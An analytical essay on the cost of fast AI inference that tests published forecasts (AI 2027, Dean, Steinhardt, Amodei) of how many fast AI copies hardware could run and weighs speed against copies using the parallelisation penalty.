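On a fixed budget, each fast copy takes the place of five standard ones, because it generates tokens 2.5 times as fast and each token costs twice as much. When Anthropic launched fast mode in February 2026, it charged six times the standard price for the same speedup, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*, so each fast copy took the place of 15 standard ones.

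Better serving technology could explain the whole price cut. If the operator changes only the batch size, throughput is proportional to one minus the ratio of speed to top speed. For a standard speed of 53 tokens per second, a sixfold fall in throughput at 2.5 times the speed implies a top speed of about 150, and a twofold fall implies about 210, so a 40 per cent higher top speed would be enough. But Anthropic may also have accepted a lower margin, or may have set the first price high because it had few chips to spare. The price ratio alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

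The loss of copies could be much larger than the price increase suggests, because margins can absorb the extra hardware cost. SemiAnalysis puts the hardware cost of GLM-5 at $0.17 per million tokens at 50 tokens per second. With eight input tokens for each output token, that is about $1.50 per million output tokens and their accompanying input. Anthropic charges $104 for the same mix on Fable 5.2 if none of the input is cached. Fable is probably more expensive to run, and its price also has to cover research and training. But if hardware is a small part of the price, a company can double the price while its hardware cost per token rises eightfold and still earn more on every token. On SemiAnalysis' curve for DeepSeek V4 Pro on the B300, going from 30 to 75 tokens per second raises the cost about eightfold.

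Fast mode also doubles the price of input, although it isn't meant to speed up prefill. If the standard prices match Anthropic's costs, $64 of the $104 pays for input and $40 for output. In fast mode the customer pays $208 and prefill still costs $64, which leaves $144 for decode, 3.6 times as much as before. The doubled price would then cover a 3.6-fold fall in decode throughput, and a fast copy would take the place of nine standard ones in decode instead of five.

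The scarcity of fast service is reflected partly in limits and partly in prices. Anthropic gives fast mode its own rate limits, and Claude Code returns to standard speed when a user reaches them, according to Anthropic's *Fast mode* page. Fast and standard service also keep separate caches, so a user who switches mid-session pays for the whole conversation again as new input. Anthropic describes fast mode only as a different configuration of the same model, though separate caches would make sense if fast requests went to a separate pool of servers. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* argues that fast mode needs no special hardware, only smaller batches on the same GPUs. That is plausible for a 2.5-fold speedup, since standard GPU benchmarks cover the same range of speeds.

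Using a smaller model can also increase speed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (February 2026) advertised more than 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras, but Spark is a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex. Comparing its price or speed with the full model's would mix the cost of speed with the saving from a smaller model.

### A pool of GPUs or dedicated chips

Z.ai and Xiaomi built their fast services on GPUs they already had. In Shan and colleagues' setup, ordinary and fast requests share one group of prefill servers. A router sends the fast requests to servers running TileRT and the rest to servers running vLLM. On 1,000 B200s running GLM-5, moving 100 GPUs to fast service would remove about 620 copies running at 50 tokens per second and add about 11 running at 340. The operator can move the GPUs back in software when demand changes, even from hour to hour. Harris, writing for the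 company that sells the GPUs, points out that they can also switch to training.

An operator using dedicated chips sets its fast capacity when it orders them. If it spends a tenth of its hardware budget on speed, half of those chips sit idle when customers want half as much, and it has to turn away half the demand when they want twice as much. Shan and colleagues estimate that changing the mix takes months of moving racks and cables. OpenAI has made a large commitment of this kind to Cerebras, in an agreement that Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* reports covers up to 750 megawatts of computing power.

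Whether dedicated chips pay off depends on how much better they are and how busy they stay. Suppose they run *r* times as many fast copies per dollar as GPUs do, and that GPUs always have other useful work. The dedicated chips are then cheaper if

**share of time in use > 1 ÷ r**

With a threefold advantage, dedicated chips have to be busy more than a third of the time. Published speeds aren't enough to determine *r*, because they don't include how many copies each system runs. A company that runs fast copies on its own research day and night could keep dedicated chips busy almost all the time, so it would gain little from being able to reassign them. Demand is much harder to predict for a company that sells speed to customers.

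The top speed a system can reach matters too. ServeTheHome reports from NVIDIA's talk at the 2026 Hot Chips conference that the output of Rubin GPUs drops sharply at high speeds per user, and that NVIDIA wants customers to add LPX racks for those speeds. For work that loses its value after a few seconds, an operator may accept a poor *r* to get a speed that its GPUs can't reach.

GPUs can switch to fast decode in software, but someone first has to prepare a TileRT program for each new model. Dedicated chips also need such preparation, but GPUs without a fast program can still serve the new model at ordinary speed. Buyers can also limit their risk by combining GPUs with dedicated chips. In NVIDIA's pairing, only the LPUs are tied to fast decode, and the Rubin GPUs beside them can go back to ordinary serving. daily.dev reports that Amazon's cloud business is doing something similar with its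 own Trainium 3 chips and Cerebras wafers.

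## Testing the claims of 30 and 50 times human speed

OpenAI's Ultrafast services run at about 430 to 750 tokens per second, or 33 to 58 times human thinking speed by the measure used in *AI 2027*. Companies can therefore already sell the speeds in the best-known forecasts of AI workforces. Those forecasts also give the number of copies running that fast, usually hundreds of thousands or more, which announcements of fast services omit. Dean published the inputs behind such numbers, so anyone can check whether the same chips could run that many copies at that speed.

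### The claims

*AI 2027* describes a fictional company called OpenBrain. In March 2027 it "runs 200,000 Agent-3 copies in parallel", which together do as much work as 50,000 duplicates of the top human coder sped up 30 times. According to a footnote, the copies think at 30 times human speed and use 6 per cent of the company's compute, and roughly eight of them make up each coder. At that ratio, 200,000 copies would make 25,000 coders, half the stated number. By September OpenBrain has a better model, Agent-4, and "300,000 copies are now running at about 50x the thinking speed of humans."

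Dean's summary is bolder. It expects a leading company to run "about 1M copies of superintelligent AIs at 50x human thinking speed" by the end of 2027, again on 6 per cent of its compute. The detailed table gives lower figures:

| Quarter of 2027 | Chips | Weights in the model | Copies | Tokens per second per copy | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,000 | 10 trillion | 300,000 | 230 | 69 million |
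| Second | 6,000 | 10 trillion | 400,000 | 290 | 116 million |
| Third | 8,000 | 5 trillion | 500,000 | 360 | 180 million |
| Fourth | 10,000 | 2 trillion | 600,000 | 430 | 258 million |

The scenario's total output more than doubles as its copies get faster, although raising the speed of each copy normally lowers total output. At 345 tokens per second, the lower conversion of 30 times human speed, 200,000 copies produce 69 million tokens per second. At 575 to 650 tokens per second, 300,000 copies produce 173 to 195 million.

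Trading speed against the number of copies cannot produce the million-copy headline. The headline claims more copies than the table gives for the fourth quarter, and each copy is faster, so total output would be 575 to 650 million tokens per second, more than twice the table's total. Timing explains part of the gap, because the table averages over a quarter and the summary describes the end of the year. But Dean gives the company an average of 15 million H100-equivalents in that quarter and at most about 20 million by December, an increase of at most a third. The rest would have to come from a smaller model, smaller caches or better use of the chips.

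### Dean's two extremes

Dean expected AI companies to design their own inference chips by 2027, and based the forecast on a hypothetical chip with 60 times the area of an H100, 17.8 TB of memory and 720 TB per second of bandwidth. Those specifications are closer to a rack's than to a present-day chip's. NVIDIA's GB200 rack has 13.4 TB of memory and 576 TB per second of bandwidth.

Dean then works out what 1,000 of these chips could do when running a model of 10 trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, with 20,000 tokens of context per copy.

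| | Many slow copies | Few fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per instance | 1 | 10 |
| Batch size | 440 | 10 |
| Weights read per step | 5 TB | 5 TB |
| Caches read per step | 11 TB | 0.25 TB |
| Bandwidth of the instance | 720 TB per second | 7,200 TB per second |
| Tokens per second per copy | 45 | 1,350 |
| Copies on 1,000 chips | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Total tokens per second | 19.8 million | 1.35 million |

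At the slow end, the weights take 5 TB of each chip's memory, and Dean sets aside another 1.8 TB for other uses. The remaining 11 TB holds 440 caches of 25 GB each. The chip reads 16 TB per step, which takes 22 milliseconds. At the fast end, ten chips share the reading for only ten copies.

Going from one end to the other makes each copy 30 times faster, leaves one copy for every 440 and cuts total output by a factor of about 15. For the same speedup, Steinhardt's rule for spreading a model over more chips would leave one copy for every 164. Dean's trade therefore loses more copies than the rule predicts, even though it leaves out the time the ten chips would need to exchange results.

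Two of the inputs need checking, starting with the cache. Dean assumes a model 50,000 numbers wide with 250 layers. Storing a key and a value of that width in every layer for 20,000 tokens takes 250 GB at half a byte per number, but the batch of 440 implies 25 GB. According to a footnote, Dean multiplied by 0.1 to allow for grouped-query attention. Without that reduction, only 44 copies would fit on a chip. The reduction is fair, since Llama-3-70B already cuts its cache by a factor of eight and latent attention saves more.

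The table gives the chip 17.8 TB of memory, but a footnote describes 360 memory stacks of 24 GB, which total 8.6 TB, about half as much. With 8.6 TB, the slowest setting would run about 73 copies per chip instead of 440. The faster settings would hardly change, because they leave much of the memory empty.

### The middle setting

The forecast for early 2027 lies between the extremes, with 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second on 4,000 chips. That makes 75 copies per chip. If memory reading alone sets the pace,

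**speed = chip bandwidth ÷ (weights ÷ chips per instance + copies per chip × cache per copy)**

The 75 caches take up 1.875 TB, and each chip must read them at every step however the operator divides the model. With one chip per instance, the chip also reads all 5 TB of weights, and each copy gets 105 tokens per second. With four chips, each reads 1.25 TB of weights, and each copy gets 230 tokens per second. With ten chips, each copy gets 303. Even with unlimited chips per instance, reading the caches would limit each copy to 384 tokens per second.

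So 300,000 copies could not quite reach 30 times human speed on these chips. *AI 2027* has only 200,000 copies at that speed, or 50 per chip, which raises the ceiling to 576 tokens per second. Reaching 345 to 390 tokens per second then takes six to nine chips per instance.

All of this assumes that chips exchange results instantly. Dean says that the curves don't fully account for communication between chips, but is fairly confident that it wouldn't change them much. The model's 250 layers make that doubtful. Erdil counts four exchanges per layer, so every token needs 1,000 exchanges in sequence. At 230 tokens per second, four chips per instance have no time left for them. Eight chips finish reading in 3.5 of the 4.3 milliseconds available, leaving 0.9 microseconds per exchange. Erdil used about 9 microseconds for an exchange inside one H100 server. Davies and colleagues assumed 0.2 to 1.5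 microseconds in their study of hardware limits, so Dean's middle setting needs communication near the fast end of what chip designers hope for.

### Arithmetic becomes a limit too

Dean measures serving capacity by bandwidth alone, but arithmetic also matters when a chip runs dozens of copies of such a large model. Each imagined chip has the arithmetic capacity of 100 H100s, or about 395 quadrillion operations per second at 4-bit precision. If the model uses all 10 trillion weights for every token, each token takes 20 trillion operations, so a chip can produce at most about 19,750 tokens per second.

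The middle setting needs 17,250 tokens per second from each chip, which is 87 per cent of that peak. The scenario's 200,000 copies need up to 99 per cent, and the slow extreme needs 100 per cent. Epoch AI's best fit to real benchmarks was 65 per cent of peak. At that rate, 4,000 chips could run about 220,000 copies at 230 tokens per second, or 130,000 at 390, even with no other delays and no prefill.

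A mixture-of-experts model would ease this limit. Dean treats every model as an equivalent dense one, and gives the example of a model with 20 trillion weights that uses 2.5 trillion per token. That model needs a quarter of the arithmetic of its dense equivalent, but its weights fill 10 TB instead of 5, so the middle setting would need eight chips per instance instead of four. A single measure of capacity can't capture both the drop in arithmetic and the rise in memory. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 index that compares inference hardware by arithmetic, memory and communication between chips.

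### Allowing for real efficiency

The calculations so far use peak specifications, which real servers don't reach. They also leave out speculative decoding, which raises speed considerably but which Dean did not include. The next table corrects for both. For the imagined chips, it uses the efficiency that Epoch AI fitted to GB200 racks, which is 30 per cent of peak bandwidth and 65 per cent of peak arithmetic, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per step. It assumes 16 chips per instance and six drafted tokens with an acceptance rate of 0.8, which yields 3.95 tokens per step. The caches shrink with the model, from 25 GB at 10 trillion weights to about 16 GB at 5 trillion and 8.5 GB at 2 trillion. The table leaves out drafting time and prefill, so it overestimates speed.

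| Claim | Copies claimed | Copies, dense model | Copies, mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, first quarter: 230 tokens per second | 300,000 | 89,000 | 320,000 |
| Agent-3: 345–390 | 200,000 | 38,000–47,000 | 77,000–123,000 |
| Agent-4: 575–650 | 300,000 | 32,000–55,000 | 0–47,000 |
| Dean, fourth quarter: 430 | 600,000 | 384,000 | 912,000 |
| Dean, summary: 575–650 | 1 million | 99,000–172,000 | 126,000–327,000 |

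The two rows from Dean's detailed table hold up reasonably well. A mixture-of-experts model would meet both, while a dense one would fall short by a factor of about three in the first quarter and less than two in the fourth. The claims of 30 and 50 times human speed hold up less well. The estimated number of copies is a fifth to three fifths of the claimed number for Agent-3 and less than a fifth for Agent-4. The estimate of zero copies for Agent-4 arises because sixteen chips don't have time to read even the weights at 650 tokens per second.

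The fixed delay matters most at these speeds. Epoch AI fitted its figure of 5 milliseconds per step to a model with 61 layers. If the delay grew in proportion to the number of layers, a 250-layer model would lose 20 milliseconds per step, and a copy generating 3.95 tokens per step would produce at most about 190 tokens per second. An operator would need much leaner software, of the kind TileRT provides, just to bring the delay back down to 5 milliseconds. If the delay fell below that, the number of fast copies would rise quickly.

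Speculative decoding might not be available. In the scenario, Agent-3 thinks partly in neuralese, which uses vectors instead of words. A standard drafter predicts words, so it can't predict the model's next input when that input is a long list of exact numbers. Without drafting, a delay of 5 milliseconds per token limits each copy to 200 tokens per second.

Rates measured on existing systems also imply fewer copies than the forecast and the scenario claim. The forecast's 4,000 chips have as much bandwidth as 360,000 of the GPUs used in a GB200 rack. At the benchmark rate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, that many GPUs would run about 54,000 coding agents at 229 tokens per second, compared with the forecast's 300,000 copies at 230. At TileRT's rate for GLM-5, they would run about 39,000 copies at 340 tokens per second, compared with the scenario's 200,000 at 345 to 390. Both models have far fewer than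 10 trillion weights, although the coding agents had contexts several times longer than Dean's.

### Assumptions that have moved since April 2025

The headline claim depends most on the model getting smaller. On the fourth quarter's 10,000 chips, running a million copies of a dense 10-trillion-weight model at 50 times human speed would need about three times the chips' peak arithmetic. With 2 trillion weights, the same number of copies would need 58 to 66 per cent of the peak. The cache has to shrink as well. If each copy still had a 25 GB cache, memory reads would limit a million copies to 288 tokens per second each, half the target.

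Dean reduces the model from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion by assuming that the AI researchers in the scenario achieve an extreme improvement in algorithmic efficiency. This reasoning is partly circular, because many fast copies speed up the research, the research shrinks the model, and the smaller model makes room for many fast copies.

The starting size may be too high. Dean scaled up an estimate of 200 billion active weights for GPT-4o by the square root of 1,000, the assumed growth in training compute. That gives 6.3 trillion, which the forecast rounds up to 10 trillion. Leading laboratories don't publish the sizes of their models, but the largest open models are smaller than this and very sparse. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights in total, and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion. If closed models are similar, the same hardware can run more and faster copies than the forecast's starting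 size would allow.

Context length, however, has grown. Dean assumed 20,000 tokens per copy, but the median request in SemiAnalysis' recorded coding sessions has 142,000 tokens of input, seven times as many. Caches that use less memory per token have offset much of this growth. Dean's 25 GB works out at 1.25 MB per token, while Kimi K2.6 needs about 35 KB, so a copy with 142,000 tokens takes up 5 GB. If the cache followed the even scaling used in the table above, a model ten times the size of Kimi K2.6 would need about 23 GB at that length, close to Dean's 25 GB.

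The chip assumption is harder to judge. Dean had not yet accounted for NVIDIA's 2025 Rubin announcement, and expected a version of Rubin that would take 40 milliseconds to read its whole memory once. Pope's figure for Rubin is about 15 milliseconds, which means more bandwidth per byte stored and favours speed. But the forecast spends its compute on chips with twice as much bandwidth per unit of arithmetic as an H100, while NVIDIA's racks have moved towards less. The first quarter's budget of 400,000 H100-equivalents is equivalent to about 2,200 GB200 racks, which have only 44 per cent of the bandwidth of Dean's 4,000 chips. With four racks per instance and no delays, these racks could run about 110,000 copies at 230 tokens per second, nearly two thirds fewer copies than with the special chip.

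The forecast left out improvements in serving software, mainly speculative decoding and programs that remove delays, which have made high speeds possible sooner than hardware alone would have. Dean forecast 430 tokens per second for the last quarter of 2027, and OpenAI reached about that speed on Blackwell GPUs in 2026.

### How the authors have revised their forecasts

The authors have mostly revised their dates. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, largely because its authors now expected AI to speed up research less before then. Two months later, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, it moved the scenario's takeoff from 2027 to between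 mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The forecasts then began to move earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, moved the median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the timelines slightly further. By the project's November 2026 update, all its authors thought that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

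Changing the date affects the number of copies only through the hardware and models available at the time. If Agent-3 arrived in 2028 instead of 2027, it would run on newer chips, and the same 200,000 copies would be easier to serve. Returning the date to 2027 removes that extra year of chip development.

### Steinhardt's model for 2030

*What will GPT 2030 look like*, also by Steinhardt, forecasts that a 2030 model, called GPT2030, will work at 5 times human speed by default, with a middle range of 0.5 to 20 times. Steinhardt takes human speed to be 500 tokens per minute, or 8.3 per second, so 5 times human speed is 42 tokens per second. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra already generate about 53 tokens per second in standard service. Steinhardt adds that an operator could raise GPT2030's speed to 125 times human, about 1,040 tokens per second, at a fifth of the throughput.

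Steinhardt derives the number of copies from the compute used to train GPT2030. He estimates that this compute could instead run the model for 1.8 million years of work at human speed, with a range of 0.4 to 10 million. If training lasts 1.2 years, the same chips could run 1.5 million copies at human speed, or 300,000 copies at 5 times human speed with the same total output. Under Steinhardt's rule, raising the speed by another factor of 25, to 125 times human speed, divides the number of copies by 125, leaving 2,400.

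The forecast also describes 360,000 agents each doing a year's work in three days. That would take 360,000 copies running at once at 125 times human speed, 150 times as many as these chips can run. The chips could do the same work in 150 rounds of three days, which would take 1.2 years, the length of the training run. The figure of 360,000 therefore describes how much work the training budget buys over those 1.2 years.

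The estimate of 1.5 million copies is optimistic because it assumes that chips do as much useful arithmetic when writing text as in training, whereas decoding usually leaves much of their arithmetic capacity idle. The amount of training is also very uncertain. Karnofsky estimated 100 million copies for a year, based on a training run 100 times larger, but Steinhardt would have expected about 18 million for a run of that size.

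Whether 2,400 copies could reach 125 times human speed depends on how much faster the model runs when it is divided among more chips. According to a footnote in the forecast, GPT-3 would run at least 30 times faster on 576 A100s than on an eight-GPU server. Erdil's equation for the time per token gives a much smaller gain. With 96 layers and 1 microsecond per hop, the model runs fastest on about 58 A100s, where it is 2.8 times faster than on the eight-GPU server. On 576 GPUs it is only 1.3 times faster, because results have to travel farther between GPUs.

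Chip design has also made this method less effective. The forecast ranks GPUs by the serial speed they could reach with work spread as widely as is useful, and the score falls from 87 million for the A100 with 80 GB to 7.2 million for the H100. Part of that drop comes from using a peak rate for the H100 that is higher than its 16-bit rate. With the 16-bit rate, the H100 scores about 30 million, about a third of the A100's score.

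Operators have reached the target speed by other means. Xiaomi's model on TileRT passed 1,000 tokens per second in 2026, four years ahead of the forecast, but this is weak evidence of how many copies of a larger model could run that fast.

Speed also changes while a model is in service. A later comment on *What will GPT 2030 look like* reports that one version of GPT-4 slowed from about 3,000 tokens per minute shortly after release to 1,200, and a version of GPT-3.5 slowed from 6,000 to 3,000. A likely reason is that more users came to share the same chips, so a forecast of a model's speed depends partly on how heavily its operator's chips will be used.

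### Amodei's millions of instances

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a less precise claim in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", in which the company that trains a model can use the same resources to run "millions of instances of it", each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He says that number of instances matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027.

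In a footnote, Amodei bases the speed on AI systems of the time, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. He puts this at 10 to 100 times human speed. Writing a page of 250 to 500 words in 20 seconds takes 17 to 33 tokens per second. That is 15 to 30 times as fast as someone typing 50 words per minute, but only 1.3 to 2.5 times human thinking speed by the measure used in *AI 2027*. Reading, which is prefill, is faster than writing.

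Taken this way, the claim is easy to meet. A B300 runs about 22 copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro at 30 tokens per second in the coding-agent benchmark, so 100,000 of these GPUs would run 2.2 million copies. A much larger model would need more chips, but 30 tokens per second is the speed of ordinary, cheap service.

Readers may take "human speed" to mean thinking speed, which makes the claim much harder to meet. Ten times human thinking speed is 130 tokens per second. At 124 tokens per second, nearly that speed, a GB300 runs about 1.2 copies, so 100,000 GPUs would run about 120,000 copies. A hundred times human thinking speed is 1,300 tokens per second, which is faster than the top speeds OpenAI and Cerebras announced for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a footnote, Amodei says he doesn't expect speed to rise quickly, because larger models slow AI down while better chips speed it up, and the two effects had roughly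 cancelled out so far.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei repeated the definition and then asked readers to imagine 50 million geniuses who take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. He used the number in a thought experiment about national security and didn't derive it from hardware. At 1.2 copies per GPU, 50 million copies at ten times human thinking speed would need about 42 million GB300s. NVIDIA had sold about 3.5 million GPUs in GB200 and GB300 racks by the end of 2025.

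A commenter on *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, a forum copy of the first essay, finds Amodei's picture too modest. The commenter objects that the essay seems to keep a million AIs at perhaps 100 times human speed for five to ten years, when AIs could become far faster and more numerous. The commenter also expects AIs to enormously expand energy and computing. If the supply of chips grows, the speed and number of AIs can increase together.

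### The claims side by side

The table shows the recalculated figures in brackets, and the range covers dense and mixture-of-experts models. For Dean and *AI 2027*, the figures for slow copies come from Dean's method at peak specifications, with a 25 GB cache for each copy. The figures for Steinhardt come from the numbers in the forecast, and those for Amodei come from benchmarks of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

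| Claim | Tokens per second per copy | Hardware assumed | Copies at that speed | Copies if run slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, Agent-3 at 30 times human speed | 345–390 | 4,000 imagined chips | 200,000 (38,000–123,000) | 1.8 million at 45 |
| *AI 2027*, Agent-4 at 50 times | 575–650 | 8,000 imagined chips | 300,000 (0–55,000) | 4.3 million at 45 |
| Dean, first quarter of 2027 | 230 | 4,000 imagined chips | 300,000 (89,000–320,000) | 1.8 million at 45 |
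| Dean, fourth quarter of 2027 | 430 | 10,000 imagined chips | 600,000 (384,000–912,000) | 6 million at 45 |
| Dean, summary, at 50 times | 575–650 | 10,000 imagined chips | 1 million (99,000–327,000) | 6 million at 45 |
| Steinhardt, 2030 model at 125 times | 1,040 | The chips that trained the model | 2,400 | 300,000 at 42 |
| Amodei, compared with human reading and writing | 17–33 | Training cluster, taken here as 100,000 B300s | 2.2 million at 30 | The same |
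| Amodei, compared with thinking, at 10 times | 130 | Training cluster, taken here as 100,000 GB300s | 120,000 at 124 | 640,000 at 78 |

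## Deciding how much speed to buy

An operator serving DeepSeek V4 Pro for coding agents on 1,000 B300 GPUs can run about 22,000 copies at 30 tokens per second each, or about 160 copies at 200. The slower setting produces about 20 times as many tokens per second in total, so it finishes a large set of unrelated bug reports about 20 times sooner. But only one copy at a time can work on a long argument in which every step depends on the last, so the faster setting finishes that 6.7 times sooner.

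Speed would always be the better choice if it didn't reduce total output, because a copy that runs twice as fast can do two slow copies' jobs one after the other, while some jobs can't be split between two slow copies. The choice is hard because faster settings usually produce less text in total, and most projects fall somewhere between the bug reports and the long argument.

### The parallelisation penalty

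Economic models of research describe this middle ground with an exponent, usually written λ (lambda):

**research effort = speed × copies^λ**

If λ is 1, doubling the number of copies doubles research effort, and if λ is 0, extra copies add nothing. At 0.6, doubling the number of copies raises research effort by only 52 per cent, while doubling their speed still doubles it. This shortfall is the parallelisation penalty. Economists also call it "stepping on toes", because researchers who work at the same time often duplicate each other's results.

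Forecasters use a range of values for the exponent. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden use 0.6, but say in a footnote that they know of no good evidence for the value. Davidson's earlier takeoff model used 0.7. The AI Futures Project's model uses about 0.5 for coding, so quadrupling the number of coders has about the same effect as doubling their speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, uses 0.75, so making progress ten times as fast takes 21.5 times the research effort. It cites work by Jones and Williams that puts the exponent above 0.5.

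The evidence behind these numbers comes from research done by humans. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) describes a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs. But a growing field also takes in less able people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* discusses work by Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the apparent "stepping on toes" effect to this decline in average ability. Copies of an AI are all equally able, so λ may be closer to 1 for AI researchers than for humans.

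Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that copies of one model share the same biases, so a hundred of them may explore fewer ideas than two people who think differently. Trammell expects developers to make copies more varied eventually, but considers the current lack of variety a severe limitation.

Some models also apply the exponent differently. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to research labour and computing power combined, so the exponent reduces the benefit of faster researchers as well as of more researchers. An exponent estimated that way can't be used directly in the formula above. *GATE* (2025), which describes Epoch AI's economic model, warns that there is very little evidence for setting research parameters of this kind.

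### Which setting wins

A fast setting produces more research effort than a slow one if

**λ < log(speed ratio) ÷ log(copies ratio)**

where the copies ratio is the number of slow copies divided by the number of fast ones. For the two B300 settings, speed rises by a factor of 6.7 and the number of copies falls by a factor of 132, so the break-even λ is 0.39. All the values above are higher, and the slow setting wins.

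The best choice can also lie between the two. The next table gives research effort at four measured speeds, relative to the slowest.

| Tokens per second per copy | Copies writing on 1,000 B300s | Effort if λ = 0.5 | Effort if λ = 0.6 | Effort if λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 22,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 11,000 | 1.17 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 620 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| 200 | 160 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.17 |

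Going from 30 to 50 tokens per second is worthwhile if λ is below 0.72. Beyond 50, the number of copies falls so fast that 200 tokens per second is better than 50 only if λ is below 0.33.

Other ways of buying speed have very different break-even points:

| Way of gaining speed | Speed rises by a factor of | Copies fall by a factor of | Break-even λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 rack, from 78 to 170 tokens per second | 2.2 | 17 | 0.28 |
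| Fast mode at its February 2026 price | 2.5 | 15 | 0.34 |
| GLM-5, from conventional service at 50 to TileRT at 340 | 6.8 | 58 | 0.47 |
| Fast mode at current prices | 2.5 | 5 | 0.57 |
| Steinhardt's rule | 4 | 8 | 0.67 |
| Speculative decoding, Llama 3.1 405B at fixed cost per token | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Speculative decoding is worth using whatever the penalty, because in this case total output stays the same. Fast mode at current prices is a close call for a research team. It is worth buying if λ is 0.5, but not quite if λ is 0.6.

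These comparisons apply the formula over a wide range, from a few hundred copies to tens of thousands. A λ of 0.4, which some forecasters have considered, implies that 1,000 researchers progress only as fast as one researcher working 16 times faster. That is hard to believe, but the same value also implies that 1,000 researchers progress 2.5 times as fast as 100, which is quite plausible. A single exponent may therefore fit small changes in the number of copies but not large ones.

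Trammell argues that the exponent also cannot stay constant at the high end, because enough researchers could then make progress arbitrarily fast. He imagines a robot factory that assigns more and more engineers to improving its productivity. No number of engineers could double productivity in ten minutes, since they have to find, build and test each improvement, usually over several rounds. In Trammell's model, "parallelization technology", meaning the tools for dividing work and recombining the results, limits how many researchers a project can use at once.

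A limit of this kind can reverse the B300 result. If a project can use at most 1,000 copies, the other 21,000 copies at 30 tokens per second add nothing. With λ at 0.6, the project then makes 2.2 times as much progress with 160 copies at 200 tokens per second as it does at the 30-token setting, and 2.5 times as much with 620 copies at 100. For the same λ, the 200-token setting beats the 30-token one whenever the project can use fewer than about 3,900 copies.

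### How tool waits lower the gain

Agents that wait for tools gain less from faster generation. The table compares 30 and 200 tokens per second on the B300s for the earlier task with 20,000 tokens of writing and 100 tool calls. It counts all live agents, including those waiting for tools.

| Wait per tool call | Each task finishes faster by a factor of | Live agents fall by a factor of | Break-even λ |
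|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 132 | 0.39 |
| 1 second | 3.8 | 76 | 0.31 |
| 16.8 seconds | 1.3 | 26 | 0.08 |

The last row uses the mean tool-call time in the daily coding logs that Zhu and colleagues analysed. With waits that long, the fast setting is better only if extra agents are almost useless. An operator in that position should first buy faster machines for builds and tests.

### How well AI copies share work

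Experiments with AI agents can test the penalty more directly than the history of human research can. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. Single agents and teams had the same tools, prompts and total compute, so each team member had less compute than an agent working alone.

The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, which splits into separate questions, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent. On web browsing, a team whose members talked directly to each other did 9.2 per cent better. On a planning game where each move constrains the next, every kind of team did worse, by 39 to 70 per cent.

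A single agent has the whole history of the task in its context, whereas team members have to compress what they know into messages. Kim and colleagues also found that teams whose members worked independently amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 when a coordinator checked the work first.

Teams tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time. Stronger models pass that mark on more tasks, so a team may no longer help on tasks where it used to. The statistical model behind this pattern explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in results, though it picked the best arrangement for 87 per cent of held-out configurations. The comparison measured task performance, and a team that scores slightly lower may still be worth using if it finishes much sooner.

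*WybeCoder* (2026) tested when it is better to start a second attempt than to extend the first. Its agents write programs and prove them correct. For an agent working step by step, one long attempt was the better use of compute up to only about 22 model calls, after which two separate attempts did better. When a team of agents broke the proof into smaller goals and shared its progress, extending a single run remained better up to about 1,200 calls. The useful amount of parallel work therefore depends on how the agents are organised, as Trammell's argument implies. Separate attempts are also unusually valuable here because a proof checker can identify the one that succeeded.

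For questions without such a checker, agents can vote. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) models the choice between one agent with a large compute budget and many agents with small ones. An agent's edge over a coin flip grows with its compute raised to a power β. If *n* agents divide a fixed budget, each agent's edge shrinks by a factor of *n*^β, but a majority vote among agents with independent errors multiplies the edge by about √*n*. So while the edges are small, splitting the budget helps if β is below 0.5 and hurts if it is above. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so voting multiplies their edge by less than √*n*, and β has to be even lower for splitting to help.

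A single agent can only use the larger budget by the same deadline if it runs faster.

### What buyers pay for speed

Market prices give another estimate of what speed is worth. Erdil supposes that the value of a token to a customer grows with its speed raised to a power α, and that customers choose the speed with the highest value per dollar:

**value for money = speed^α ÷ price per token**

An α of about 3 best matched the speeds that providers offered in 2024 to the costs in his model. At that value, doubling the speed makes each token worth eight times as much. A copy that runs twice as fast also produces twice as many tokens, so an hour of its work is worth as much as an hour of work from 16 of the slower copies.

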